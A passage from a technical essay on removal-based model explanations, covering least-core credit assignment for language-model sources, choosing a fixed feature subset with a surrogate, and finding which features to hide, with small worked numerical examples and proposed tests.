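| Similarity to the original answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
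| Correctness of the new answer | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Measuring probability or similarity identifies the page that produced the answer, while measuring correctness shows whether the page made the answer worse. SHAP and LossSHAP differ in the same way. Any method that generates new answers also has to deal with randomness, for instance by averaging several runs.

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) uses this kind of removal to divide payment among the creators of the sources. The method restricts the model to some of the sources, generates an answer and estimates its value with a reward model or a second language model as a judge. It then computes the egalitarian least core. The game theory applies literally here, because creators who feel underpaid can withdraw their work.

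The same choices would work poorly for finding errors. Harris and colleagues require every share to be between 0 and 1, so a source that made the answer worse can't have a negative score. They also set the value of the complete answer to 1, which leaves no sensible way to divide credit for a worthless answer.

The least core is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Harris and colleagues give an example in which an answer is good only if it uses every creator in one half of the group, so the core can divide all the payment among them. The judge wrongly accepts answers based on the other half too. With 20 creators, the judge would be wrong about only 0.1% of the subsets, but the largest excess would rise from 0 to 1/2. (Their printed formula requires both halves rather than either one, which would leave the excess at 0. The stated result needs "or" instead of "and".)

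In one paper's web search experiment, approximating the least core took about a tenth as many language model calls as other algorithms needed. This shows that the calculation takes less computation, but not that creators would accept the payments. The paper also cites 14 other works on context attribution, so a combination missing from the 2021 catalog may already have been tried in this area.

### Choosing one set of features for a whole dataset

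Suppose the hospital wants to collect only five of the model's 20 inputs. Which five would best reproduce its present predictions? We can answer this with a surrogate, the loss against the model's own output over the dataset, and a high-value subset of fixed size:

$$S^* = \underset{|S| = 5}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(F(X_S), f(X)\big)\big].$$

There are 15,504 possible sets. Training a separate model for each would be expensive, but a single surrogate can evaluate them all.

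Neither the catalog nor the 2021 experiments include this combination. Feature selection has a large literature, though, so someone may already have used the combination under another name.

The choice of behavior can change which feature we select. The earlier poor model returns *x*₁, although the label always equals *x*₂. If we try to reproduce the model's output with one feature, *x*₁ gives an average squared error of 0 and *x*₂ gives 0.09, so we select *x*₁. If we measure the error against the label instead, *x*₁ gives 0.1 and *x*₂ gives 0.01, so we select *x*₂, which the model ignores.

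Even with the right behavior, the method may fail if two features are nearly identical, because small errors in the surrogate would determine which one it selects. A single set of features for all patients can also omit one that matters a great deal for a few of them. To test the method, we could take the ten best sets, train a new model on each to reproduce the original predictions, and check whether the surrogate ranked the sets correctly. We could also repeat the search with several surrogates to see how stable the selection is, and measure the errors for small groups of patients to see whom the method serves badly.

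### Finding what would have to be hidden

A low-value subset under conditional removal shows which features we would have to hide before the others no longer supported the prediction. This might help a company that wants to publish a customer's record without revealing what its model decided.

Meaningful Perturbations already does something similar with a blur. The FIDO-CA paper also describes a search for a small region whose deletion would destroy the classification, and it fills that region with generated content. The idea is not new for images, but neither the catalog nor the 2021 experiments include the combination for tables.

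For *f* = *x*₁ at (1, 1), hiding *x*₁ lowers the prediction to 0.9, and hiding both features lowers it to 0.5. With a penalty of less than 0.25 per feature, the method selects both features. With marginal removal and the same penalty, it would select only *x*₁. Selecting both is correct for the company, but misleading for an engineer who reads the result as a list of the features the model uses.

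The search can also push the prediction past the average. At (1, 0), hiding *x*₁ lowers the prediction to 0.1, while hiding both features gives the average of 0.5. The method would hide only *x*₁, because the remaining feature is evidence against the original prediction. The company wants readers to learn nothing about the decision, so it should instead minimize the distance from the average prediction.

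A good test is to train a new model to predict the original decisions from the published features. If it does better than it could with no features, the method hid too little. The new model should also receive the list of hidden features, because the choice of what to hide can reveal the decision, as it can in L2X. If that choice does reveal the decision, the company would have to hide the same features for every customer.

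### The core under conditional removal

Delbianco and Tohmé use baselines, as do Nagarajan and colleagues, while Harris and colleagues restrict the model's sources. None of them computes the core from conditional predictions, although Delbianco and Tohmé point out that their method would work with conditional expectations. Doing so could show how much of a feature's score depends on the rule for sharing credit between correlated features.

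In the two-feature example, conditional removal gives *x*₁ alone a gain of 0.5, *x*₂ alone a gain of 0.4, and both together a gain of 0.5. The individual gains add up to 0.9, but there is only 0.5 to divide, so the core is empty. The least core gives the features 0.3 and 0.2, the same scores as SHAP, and each score is 0.2 less than the feature's individual gain. With ten identical copies of *x*₁, each copy would have an individual gain of 0.5 but receive only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.45. The scores alone don't show this shortfall, so it could be a useful measure of redundancy.

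The shortfall depends on whichever group has the strongest claim, so one badly estimated prediction could change it. This risk is greater with conditional removal than with a baseline, because the conditional distribution is also an estimate. We would start with simulated data whose distribution we know, gradually increase the correlation between features, and compare the estimated shortfall with the exact one. If the estimate also rises when the features are independent but the sample is small, that rise comes from estimation error rather than redundancy.
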